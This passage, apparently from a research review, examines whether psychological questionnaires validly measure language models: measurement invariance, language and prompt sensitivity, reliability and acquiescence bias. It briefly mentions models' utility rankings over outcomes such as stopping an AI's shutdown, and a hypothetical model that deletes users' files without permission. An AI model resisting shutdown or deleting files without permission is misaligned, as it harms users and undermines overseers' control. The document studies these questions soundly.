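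Cipriani and colleagues have since run the multi-group test, though on personas. They told GPT-4o-mini to answer as British adults of a given age, gender and, usually, ethnicity, and compared about 300 simulated people with about 300 real ones on each of four scales. Two of the scales already existed, and the researchers built the other two by factor-analyzing simulated answers before giving them to real people.

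| Scale | Same factors | Same loadings | Same intercepts | Same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing signs of climate change (existing) | No | No | No | No |
| Confidence with digital technology (existing) | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Shame and guilt about using AI (new) | Yes | Yes | Nearly: CFI fell by 0.011 | No |
| Anxiety about AI (new) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Cipriani and colleagues suggest that the new scales did better because the model responds to the common meaning of an item and is less influenced by the quirks of a particular human sample. Selection is a simpler explanation, because the new scales contain only items that had already formed clear groups in the model's answers. Schwartz's values questionnaire and the Big Five inventories were developed from human data, as were the two scales that failed. The equal-noise step was also unusually hard to pass, because the researchers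 averaged each simulated person's answers over three prompt wordings, which removes noise that a real person's single answer still contains.

Averages on the anxiety scale are safer to compare because the intercepts are equal. Simulated and real people differed on four of its five subscales, most likely because GPT-4o-mini misrepresents how anxious British adults are. Even when groups match, the individuals in them may not. On the technology scale, the researchers paired each real person with a simulated one of the same age and gender, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) between their scores was 0.19.

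Under COSMIN, the anxiety scale would get a "sufficient" rating for measurement invariance, the two existing scales would get "insufficient", and the shame scale is borderline. These ratings apply to one model portraying British adults. Default models are likely to do worse. In the data that Zierahn and colleagues collected from 244 models, four of the Big Five traits merged, so a comparison with people would probably fail at the configural step.

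### The same questions in other languages

COSMIN counts each translation of a questionnaire as a separate instrument, and results from language models give some support for doing so. For *AIPsychoBench* (2025), Xie, Ma and colleagues gave six models 21 psychological scales with 777 items, in English and in seven machine translations. Two researchers checked a sample of the translations. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores differed from those in English by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score.

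The largest shift was 20.2%, in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. That would be 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. Psychopathy scores were 11% to 12% higher in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese than in English, which could matter to anyone who screens models for dark traits in only one language. Trait scores on a standard Big Five inventory changed by at most 4.5% in any language.

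Such shifts have at least two explanations. A model may really show a different character in Arabic because it learned Arabic from different texts. Or the Arabic item may be easier to agree with than the English one, which would be a difference in intercepts. Xie and colleagues prefer the first explanation and see no need to remove the shifts. But they compared only average scores, which cannot separate the two explanations, so the COSMIN rating would be "indeterminate". They also do not report how much the scores vary between repeated English runs, so some of the shifts near 5% may be noise.

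Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had models answer as 30 Lithuanian employees, once with the items in Lithuanian and once in English. Item averages differed by 0.26 points between the languages, about five times the 0.05-point difference between repeated runs. The gap between languages ranged from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok 4.1. This test cannot separate a change in the portrayed character from a change in the items.

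Ranking models requires less measurement invariance than comparing their scores. If a Russian translation adds the same amount to every model's score, the order of the models stays the same. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the stability of rankings with 224 scenarios that each offer two defensible courses of action. One set contrasts sacred with secular values, and the other obedience with emancipation. Twenty models answered in English, and eleven of them also answered in Russian. The ranking of the models was more stable than expected by chance across languages, topics, roles and temperatures, even though changing these conditions could move scores by more than 20% of the scale.

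The order of the options could also produce a stable ranking. The two options always appeared in the same order, and in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify, the option that raised the score came second. A model that tends to pick the second option would rank high in both languages whatever its values. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but no record remains of how large the pilot was or which models it used.

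### Thirty-seven models as Lithuanian employees

The language comparison was a small part of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit, which is mainly about whether personas can replace people in a survey. The human data came from 263 employees who, in spring 2020, answered 68 items about engagement, performance and attitudes toward change at work. The items form 12 subscales. Each of 37 models received profiles of real employees, including details such as age, education, role and sector, and answered as those people. Together, the models completed about 65,000 questionnaires.

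In the main comparison, every model simulated the same 100 employees. The researchers scored each model's answers from 0 to 1 on how well they matched the human data in five respects: the distribution of answers, the correlations between items, Cronbach's alpha, the link from attitudes through engagement to performance, and differences between groups such as managers and other staff.

| Source of the 100 answer sheets | Score |
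|---|---|
| The real employees | 0.886 |
| Statistical baseline | 0.824 |
| Best model (MiniMax-M3) | 0.814 |
| Worst model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.586 |

The baseline is a Gaussian copula, which generates artificial data without using the wording of the items. The researchers fitted it to answers from the 163 employees outside the comparison. It records how often people chose each answer to each item and how the items correlate. To create an artificial respondent, it draws 68 random numbers from bell curves, correlated in the same way as the items, and converts each number into a percentile. If 75% of people answered 3 or lower on an item and 95% answered 4 or lower, a draw at the 80th percentile becomes a 4.

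The best of 37 language models did no better than the copula. But the copula had an advantage, because it was built from 163 completed questionnaires and the models had only profiles. A researcher with no human data could not build the copula. However, showing the models real people's answers as examples did not close the gap with the human data. The ranking also depends on how the five criteria are weighted. With more weight on group differences and the link to performance, the best model scores 0.80 and the copula 0.70.

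Reliability looked fine throughout. On the 18-item scale of attitudes toward change, alpha was 0.92 in people and within 0.08 of that in every model. But the models' answers were too coherent, which makes internal consistency look better than the human data warrant. One measure of this is the average correlation between items from different subscales divided by the average correlation between items from the same subscale. The ratio was above 0.85, which suggests that two subscales are barely distinguishable, for 33% of subscale pairs in people and 67% in the average model. A persona described as a hardworking manager seems to score high on everything that sounds like hard work, including subscales that real employees answer differently.

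The models also used less of the answer scale than people did. A classifier could tell each model's answer sheets from human ones almost perfectly, but it could not do so for answer sheets simulated from a copula fitted to all 263 employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tried a formal invariance check but dropped it because the factor models often failed to converge. Invariance between these personas and the employees is therefore "indeterminate" under COSMIN, although the merged subscales make a pass unlikely.

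The models did better on comparisons between personas, reproducing the role difference found in humans without adding a large gender difference. When the researchers changed only a profile's role, from ordinary employee to manager or back, scores moved by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the difference of 0.46 between human employees and managers. Changing the gender moved scores by only 0.06, and the human data showed no clear gender difference.

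The items may still work differently for different personas. Cipriani and colleagues tested this by comparing simulated men with simulated women. Intercepts matched on both new scales about AI, but on the climate scale, constraining them to be equal cut the CFI from about 0.82 to 0.64. A gap between male and female personas on the climate scale could therefore easily come from individual items.

### Is full invariance too much to ask?

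*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires researchers to show equal intercepts across groups before comparing their scores. For items with only a few response options, the requirement applies to thresholds, the levels of the construct at which a respondent moves from one answer to the next. Almost no comparison of models with people would meet this requirement.

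Researchers who compare cultures have argued over the same rule for years, in a dispute that Didenko and colleagues review. Welzel, Boehnke, Fischer, Kusano and others consider strict invariance an excessive requirement for comparing countries, while Meuleman and colleagues show that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Welzel has a stake in the dispute because he created the index of emancipative values on which one of GYROval's two scales is modeled. Sokolov found that this index is not invariant across countries even when the respondents are human, and that only its items on reproductive and sexual choice were comparable.

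The wider World Values Survey has similar problems. Alemán and Woods found in 2016 that its value orientations lack even equal factors and loadings outside advanced post-industrial democracies, according to *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026). So the survey that researchers most often use to place models among human cultures fails before the scalar step even when all the respondents are human.

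This supports the critics of strict invariance in one respect, since it would be odd to reject a questionnaire for models because of a test that it also fails for people. But if Dutch and Nigerian averages are not comparable with each other, a claim that a model's values are closer to Dutch ones still has two unreliable reference points. The shortened version of Schwartz's questionnaire in the European Social Survey is a better choice, since earlier studies found equal loadings across countries. Equal loadings allow researchers to compare how values relate to one another, but are not enough to compare averages.

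Comparing answers item by item has the same problem. Wightman and colleagues gave ten models questions from the European Social Survey and measured how far each model's answers were from those of 50,116 people. They divided this distance by the number of answer options and subtracted the result from 1 to get an alignment score. The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. If people's answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answered 3 would score 0.76, and one that always answered 5 would score 0.60. Differences about as large as those between the ten models could therefore come from how readily a model picks extreme answers.

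COSMIN's criterion is milder than the strict rule, since it requires only that there be no *important* differences between groups. Whether a difference is important depends on the size of the gap that researchers want to explain. On a four-item scale scored from 1 to 5, a single faulty item could produce a one-point gap only if its intercept were off by four points, the full width of the scale. A quarter-point gap needs an error of one point, as in the benevolence example. A general tendency to agree is a bigger problem than one faulty item because it shifts every forward-keyed item at once.

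## Repeated and reworded questions: reliability and measurement error

Before comparing two models' scores, researchers need to know how much one model's score varies when the model has not changed. COSMIN covers this with two properties, reliability and measurement error. Studies of language models use "reliability" for at least three checks, and a questionnaire can pass one and fail the others.

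### Three ways of asking again

Researchers can run the same prompt again. They can also change only the prompt's form, for instance by labeling the answers A to E instead of 1 to 5, reversing their order or rephrasing the instructions. Or they can reword the item but keep its meaning, so that "Is talkative" becomes "Has a lot to say".

Changing a prompt's form is closer to retesting a patient than running the same prompt again is. A retested patient also gets the same questionnaire twice, but on different days, perhaps after a bad night's sleep, and a reliable score has to stay stable despite such changes. Changing the prompt's form likewise alters circumstances that should not affect the answer, while a second run of the same prompt differs only by chance. Rewording the items is like giving patients a parallel form, a second questionnaire written to measure the same thing.

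COSMIN's rule about versions strictly requires a new rating when the option labels change from numbers to letters. But a researcher who reports that a model is agreeable means this to apply beyond numbered options. If the conclusion is meant to hold for any sensible prompt, differences in scores across such prompts count as error.

### Identical answers at temperature zero

Repeated runs at a temperature of zero hardly differ, so any questionnaire on which models get different scores will have a reliability close to 1, even if its items are nonsense. A model that assigns a probability of 51% to "agree" and 49% to "disagree" will answer "agree" every time, because it always picks the more probable answer, but a trivial change to the prompt could reverse that answer.

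Models often repeat their answers even at higher temperatures. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found that personality inventories gave very stable scores across runs and temperatures, while depression and anxiety scales were the least stable. However, *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports high volatility over repeated measurements. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients from published cases, and 30% of item-condition combinations produced the same score in all 50 conversations. Despite this consistency, the models' scores did not match the patients' published scores.

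Stability can also come from the way researchers present the items. *CAPE* (2025) reports that models answer more consistently when earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation, because they use their earlier answers as examples. Keeping this history also shifted personality scores, with extreme shifts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

### Early tests of prompt sensitivity

Three early studies changed the prompt while keeping the temperature at or near zero, so random sampling explains little or none of what they found. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models a 300-item Big Five inventory, using three prompts from other research groups. ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57 with the prompt that had lettered options, 3.22 with the one that had numbered options and 2.47 with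 the one that just asked for a number from 1 to 5. The researchers also reversed the options or the direction of the scale. Of 30 comparisons per model, 29 showed a significant difference for ChatGPT and between 19 and 26 did for the Llama models.

Judging by the scores, the cause may be that ChatGPT wrote much the same digits with both versions of the third prompt, whatever the digits meant. In the original version, 1 meant "agree" and 5 meant "disagree", and the reversed version swapped the two. Extraversion was 2.47 with the original version and 3.60 with the reversed one, about equally far below and above the midpoint of 3. The other four traits show a similar pattern. A preference for certain labels is a response set, the subject of the next section.

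Gupta and colleagues did not calculate an intraclass correlation (ICC), but one can be calculated from their published averages. Treating the four models as respondents and the three original prompts as repeated measurements gives an ICC between −0.05 and −0.15 for every trait. ChatGPT, for example, had the highest extraversion score of the four models with the first prompt and the second lowest with the third. Reliability across prompts is therefore insufficient under COSMIN. The certainty of this evidence is very low because it comes from only four models.

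In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested smaller changes on a larger scale. They converted 39 psychological instruments into 693 questions with two answer options, such as yes and no, and put them to 17 models. Adding a single space after the final colon cut Falcon-7B's share of valid answers from 100% to zero. GPT-4 kept 88% to 95% of its answers when the researchers changed spacing, punctuation or section breaks.

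Shu and colleagues also explain that their results are compatible with high alphas because alpha compares answers to different items under one prompt, whereas they compared answers to the same item under different prompts. One weakness of their measure, the percentage of unchanged answers, is that a model that answers "yes" to everything scores 100% when the options change places. Kappa would not give that model a high score, because it corrects for chance agreement.

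The Political Compass Test places respondents on an economic and a social axis according to their views on 62 propositions. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave it to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B with ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and the same sentence with "view" in place of "opinion". For each model, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the same test in 2020. Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the propositions and GPT-3.5 to 23. For instance, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with all ten versions, so the rewording changed their exact positions but not their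 broad political leaning.

### Which part of the prompt moves the answer

These studies show that prompts matter, but they do not compare the effect of the prompt with that of the attribute being measured. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, varied both in the same experiment. They gave 13 small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, a 44-item Big Five inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about dark personality traits. Each model answered as five different personas. For every persona, the researchers wrote or collected five versions of each of four prompt components:

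| Component | Example of the variation |
|---|---|
| Persona wording | The same 28-year-old technology enthusiast in different words |
| Task instruction | "Rate how much you agree" or a request to say how accurately the statement describes the respondent |
| Item wording | "Is talkative", "Has a lot to say", "Is often chatting" |
| Option symbol | 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5 |

All combinations together give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for each persona and item. The researchers recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the five answers and compared these distributions using the 1-Wasserstein distance. On a five-point scale, this is

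$$W_1(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

where $F(k)$ is the probability of answering *k* or lower. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If one prompt puts all the probability on 3 and another splits it evenly between 3 and 4, half of the probability has to move one step and the distance is 0.5. If the other half were on 5, the distance would be 1.

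The average distance between two prompts meant to be equivalent ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 on the Big Five inventory, or about half a point to a full point per item. The distance shrank with model size in some families and grew in others. It fell from 1.05 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.58 at 14 billion for Qwen3, but rose from 0.50 at 3 billion to 0.59 at 14 billion for Ministral-3.

In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols moved the answers further than rewording the persona or the item. Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions and Llama models to option symbols. This matters more for total scores than the distances suggest. The effects of rewording may cancel out in the total if one item becomes slightly easier to agree with and another harder. A new instruction or set of symbols applies to every item, so its effect can carry through to the total, and adding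 more items does not remove it.

Schwager and colleagues also calculated how much of the explained variation came from the choice of persona and how much from the four components that should not matter. For most models and most items, those four together accounted for more than half. In most models, they accounted for between 80% and 100% for the typical dark-trait item. These shares sound worse than they are because they compare four components with one. If all five had equal influence, the four would account for 80%. The shares also depend on the personas, much as reliability depends on the sample. A biography about yoga and photography gives a model little basis for answering a question about manipulating people, and more strongly contrasting personas would have reduced the share from the other four components.

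Some of the variants are not quite equivalent. For example, the original persona sometimes puts off financial reviews, but one rewrite says she struggles financially. This does not explain the main finding, since persona wording was among the components with the smallest effects. The models also put some of their probability on text other than the five answers, mostly 10% to 15% and up to about a third. This could have affected the results, but Qwen3-8B put almost none there and still had an average distance of 0.63.

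Schwager and colleagues did not test larger or closed models, so their figures may not apply to the models that most people use. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested 25 open models with up to 685 billion parameters and found that even those above 400 billion had standard deviations of more than 0.3 on five-point scales. They also found that questionnaires adapted to language models were about as unstable as the human originals, so making the items more relevant does not solve the problem. Newer closed models have done better. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), an alternative prompt with the same meaning changed the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini relatively little, though it changed other models' scores more. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire was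 the most sensitive instrument tested.

### Cultural values and the order of the options

Whether a shift is large depends on the differences that researchers want to detect. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared shifts in models' answers with differences between countries. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, at temperature zero. They reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether the model had to reply with the option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, average answers in 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, about a third of a step on the four-point answer scale. Changes in format often shifted a model's answers by more than this. A shift of one standard deviation could move a model from the middle of the 15 countries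 to about third from one end, so a claim about which country it resembles may depend on the order of the options.

The researchers also asked models to judge cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The results changed with the number of points on the response scale, the role given to the model and whether it had to explain its reasoning first. Requiring an explanation first had the largest effect, 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it changes the task as well as the form of the question.

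In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above those in others. They asked GPT-4o to choose between countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option and also found a ranking. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time, so all 11 countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking largely reflects the forced choice. But both results could be accurate, since a respondent with a slight preference may express it only when "no preference" is unavailable. Which scale better reflects how GPT-4o values lives is a question of validity.

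### Context as a source of error

A model's score may apply only to questionnaires, even if it stays the same however the prompt is formatted. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices with no writing task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having cooler people or being more democratic. Llama 3.3 70B's choices differed significantly between contexts in 37% of tests, compared with 10% when the prompt was paraphrased and 5% when the temperature was changed. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

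In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as averting a death, receiving money or stopping an AI system's shutdown. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices in each context. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, partly because the models rank nuclear war below winning money in almost any context. The order within a category was less stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

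Exchange rates, such as how much money is worth one life, varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure compares extremes, so it would exceed 1 even if the contexts differed only by chance. On average, two contexts differed by a factor of 1.55. Ratios also become erratic when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. This may explain some of the most extreme shifts, which exceeded a factor of 100 for one model. The rankings are therefore better evidence of instability than the largest exchange-rate figures.

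Earlier work on Schwartz's values had similar results. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play characters who filled in a values questionnaire after conversations on different topics. In every model, the characters' rank order on each value was less stable than people's. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), Big Five scores barely varied over five neutral trials but shifted when the researchers placed the model in a new location or described a life event.

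Whether such differences count as error depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know a model's values across all its uses should count them as error, but one who wants to know how it behaves as a news writer should test it only in that context. People also write differently in a school essay and on Reddit, and a model that does so may be adapting to its readers while its values stay the same.

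### From reliability to points on the scale

To judge whether a gap of half a point between two models is real, a developer needs the measurement error. Suppose that models' scores on a five-point benevolence scale have a standard deviation of 0.40, and that reliability across prompts is 0.70, exactly COSMIN's pass mark. The standard error of measurement is

$$SEM = 0.40 \times \sqrt{1-0.70} \approx 0.22$$

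and the smallest detectable change is

$$SDC = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.22 \approx 0.61$$

A change in a model's score therefore has to reach about 0.61 points to be distinguished from measurement error. The same threshold applies to a difference between two models, because both scores contain error. If the models' scores follow a bell curve, only about 28% of pairs differ by that much, so a questionnaire can meet COSMIN's standard for reliability and still fail to distinguish most pairs of models. With a reliability of 0.90, the smallest detectable change falls to about 0.35 points, and slightly more than half of the pairs differ by at least that much.

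The standard error of measurement is only as accurate as the reliability estimate used to calculate it. If a researcher uses the near-perfect reliability of repeated runs at temperature zero, the standard error is almost zero and even very small differences look real. The estimate has to come from prompts that vary as widely as those the conclusion is meant to cover.

Most of the studies above do not provide such a figure. Shu and colleagues report percentages of unchanged answers, Khan and colleagues report shifts in averages, and Schwager and colleagues report distances between distributions. These results show instability but not how large it is relative to the differences between models, so a strict COSMIN reviewer would rate reliability "indeterminate".

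### The missing important difference

Even a precise estimate of measurement error cannot receive a "sufficient" rating yet, because nobody has defined a minimal important change for a model's values. An instrument that can detect a shift of 0.05 points therefore gets the same "indeterminate" rating as one that can detect only shifts of 2 points or more.

The comparisons in the studies above do not fill the gap, because they show how large a shift is relative to differences between people but do not show that a smaller shift is harmless. Khan and colleagues use differences between countries, and Röttger and colleagues use differences between Biden and Trump.

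To base a threshold on behavior, a developer could test many versions of a model. Suppose the developer found that versions scoring 2.0 for risk-seeking deleted a user's files without permission in one task out of 1,000, while those scoring 2.5 did so in one out of 100. If the developer considered that increase unacceptable, half a point would be an important change. A scale that can detect changes as small as 0.35 points would then be precise enough, but one that can detect only changes of 0.61 points or more would not. The threshold would apply only to that scale and that kind of use, and it could be set this way only if the scores predict behavior.

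### Averaging over prompts

Researchers can reduce measurement error by treating the prompt as a source of error, estimating its size and averaging over several versions. Generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that divides score variation among its sources, provides the method. In Kishore (2026), *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, it serves to plan studies in which language models grade texts, but the same approach works for questionnaires. If every model takes the questionnaire with $n_p$ prompts and $n_r$ runs of each, the reliability of its average score is

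$$R=\frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_p n_r}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{mp}$ is the variance from prompts raising some models' scores more than others', and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variance between runs. Adding runs shrinks only the last term, and adding prompts shrinks the last two.

In the benevolence example, a reliability of 0.70 means that 0.112 of the total variance of 0.16 reflects real differences between models and 0.048 is error. Suppose that 0.040 of this error comes from prompts and 0.008 from runs.

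| What the researcher averages | Reliability | Standard error | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| One prompt, ten runs | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Ten prompts, one run each | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Running one prompt ten times costs as much as running ten prompts once each, but it improves reliability very little. Kishore shows the same pattern in simulated ratings. Agreement between repeated runs was 0.93, but reliability was only 0.74 once differences between prompts and between the grading models counted as error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four prompts with one run each raised it to 0.84.

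The formula suits rankings because a prompt that raises every model's score by half a point leaves the order unchanged, so the shift is not counted as error. The shift does matter when researchers compare a model with a human average or a fixed cut-off. They then have to add the variance between prompts, divided by the number of prompts, to the denominator.

Adding items is a poor substitute for adding wrappers (the text placed around an item). *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applied the theory to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Reliability would have reached only 0.02 with unlimited items, compared with 0.54 with unlimited wrappers. Probes are not questionnaires, but the result fits the finding by Schwager and colleagues that the text around an item often matters more than the item's wording.

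Estimating these variances requires many models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated them using five models, four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model and organizes its work). The reliability coefficient was 0.25, but its confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which covers most of the possible range. Prompts are easier to add than models, and Kishore recommends six to ten prompt versions, with two experts checking beforehand that they are equivalent.

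Software can automate much of the work. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a package that stores the models, prompt template, personas and questionnaire in one configuration file and runs everything with several random seeds. Another laboratory can then repeat the experiment exactly, but repeating one prompt does not show that its scores are reliable. Schelb and colleagues compared three templates and kept the one with the fewest unusable answers, 1.2% compared with 2.0% for the worst. This is a sensible way to reduce missing data, but it does not show whether all three templates would have produced the same scores. Running all three and reporting the spread in scores would take only a few more lines in the configuration file.

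Averaging removes only the errors that differ between prompts. In Kishore's simulation, every grading model favored longer texts, so averaging did not remove the bias, which was counted as real variation. A questionnaire has the same problem if a model tends to agree with statements however researchers phrase the instructions. Averaging over ten prompts would then give a precise score that is still too high.

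## Reversed items and instructed faking: response sets

Agreement bias, also called acquiescence, is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. It is the best-known response set in research on people. Directional response bias is broader and covers any tendency to favour one end of the scale or one option label, such as habitually disagreeing or picking option B. Socially desirable responding means giving the answer that makes the best impression.

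Reverse-keyed items expose only some of these habits. The table shows how a respondent would answer items about a trait that most people admire, such as agreeableness.

| What drives the answer | Forward-keyed item | Reverse-keyed item |
|---|---|---|
| A high level of the trait | Agree | Disagree |
| Agreement bias | Agree | Agree |
| A lean towards "disagree" | Disagree | Disagree |
| Socially desirable responding | Agree | Disagree |

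Reversed items separate the trait from a bias toward one end of the response scale. Researchers need other methods to detect a wish to look good, because a respondent who wants to look agreeable answers exactly like one who is agreeable.

### Separating the bias from the trait

The most thorough study of directional bias in language models comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. It starts from an equation for respondent *i*'s answer to item *j*:

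$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the respondent's trait level, $b_i$ the directional bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones, so the trait pushes the two kinds of item in opposite directions while the bias pushes both the same way. With enough items the noise averages out, and the mean raw answers to forward and reversed items are

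$$\bar{R}_f = \theta + b \qquad \bar{R}_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

$$\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r) \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items of a five-point scale and 3.4 on the reversed items before rescoring. Its trait level is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. A researcher who used only the forward items would report 4.2 and call the model high on the trait, while one who used only the reversed items would rescore 3.4 as 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 and call it low.

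If a share *p* of the items is reversed, the ordinary score equals $\theta + (1-2p)\,b$. The bias enters in full when no items are reversed and disappears when half of them are.

### Fifty-six models and a Big Five inventory

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 with open weights and 10 proprietary. Each model counted as one respondent and answered every item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

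The first analysis correlated the forward and reversed means across respondents. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward means then have low reversed means, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. It ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism in people, and from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion in models.

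Under the equation, a correlation ρ converts directly into the share of the variance between respondents that comes from bias:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_b}{\sigma^2_\theta+\sigma^2_b} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism the correlation was 0.68 in models, so bias accounts for 84% of the variance. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in models and 9% to 16% in people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Leaving them out lowers the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still implies that bias accounts for at least 77% of the variance. Reversed items often contain negations, which models handle badly, but dropping the negated items barely changed the correlations.

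These percentages describe the raw answers and overstate the effect of bias on the final scores. The inventory is nearly balanced. Neuroticism, for example, has 33 forward and 27 reversed items, so only a tenth of a model's bias reaches its score. A bias of 0.8 would move the score by 0.08 points. By the same equation, bias would explain only about 5% of the systematic differences between the models' neuroticism scores. The claim in the paper's title fits one-sided scales much better than this inventory. But on balanced scales, little difference between the models' scores remains once the bias cancels, because the models differ so little in the trait itself.

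### Consistency that comes from the keying

To test less balanced scales, Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments for risk preference, which 1,507 people had also taken. Some are questionnaires and others are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. Tasks can be one-sided too. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose B regardless of content will appear to prefer risk.

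Across all 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items when models answered, compared with −0.41 when people did. One could therefore predict almost perfectly how consistent the models would look from the share of reversed items alone, without knowing what an instrument measured.

On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average. For a scale of ten items, that gives

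$$\alpha = \frac{10 \times 0.61}{1 + 9 \times 0.61} \approx 0.94$$

which would pass for excellent internal consistency in any health journal. On balanced instruments the average correlation was close to zero, and on one task alpha fell to −0.52. Similar answers to opposite statements can make alpha negative, as they may have done for PaLM 62B. A model that answers 5 to everything gets 5 on the forward items and 1 on the reversed ones, while a model that answers 1 to everything gets the opposite. Across these two models, every forward item correlates at −1 with every reversed item.

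The pattern held in all ten combinations of conditions the researchers tried, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. They showed or hid the earlier items, read the answers from generated text or from probabilities, and presented the answer options in the usual order or flipped. One task is weaker evidence than the others because the position of its risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A respondent who takes more risks to avoid losses, as people often do, would look biased on that task.

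### Capability, and what the study leaves open

More capable models had less bias, but the evidence that size alone matters is weak. Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, correlations between size and the amount of bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, and none was significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant, so larger models may still be slightly less biased.

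The proprietary models showed less bias than the open ones, averaging 0.23 against 0.48 on the instruments with both kinds of item. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The average for people was 0.09, but this understates how biased individuals are, because one person's yea-saying cancels another's nay-saying. The study covered only ten proprietary models, tested in April and May 2026, so newer systems may well have less bias.

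Meyer and colleagues list several other limits. They tested only post-trained models, and only their default answers, without personas. Their equation omits other response habits, such as preferring the midpoint or the extremes. Most importantly here, they covered personality and risk but no values questionnaire. Bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality inventory (0.30), so a figure from one domain may not apply to another.

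One easy fix that has been suggested is to reverse the response scale on half of the items without changing their wording. Nobody has tested this yet. It should counter a bias towards a particular digit or position. But a model biased towards the word "agree" would still choose that word in its new position, so the bias would remain.

### Schwartz's questionnaire has no reversed items

Every portrait in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes someone who holds a value, so the scoring instructions for two short versions, *Twenty Item Values Inventory (TwIVI) & Ten Item Values Inventory (TIVI)*, include no reverse scoring. A model that tends to answer "like me" will therefore get high scores for both power and benevolence. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found alphas of 0.74 to 0.97 when they gave the questionnaire to four chatbots, but this tendency inflates internal consistency when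 no items are reversed.

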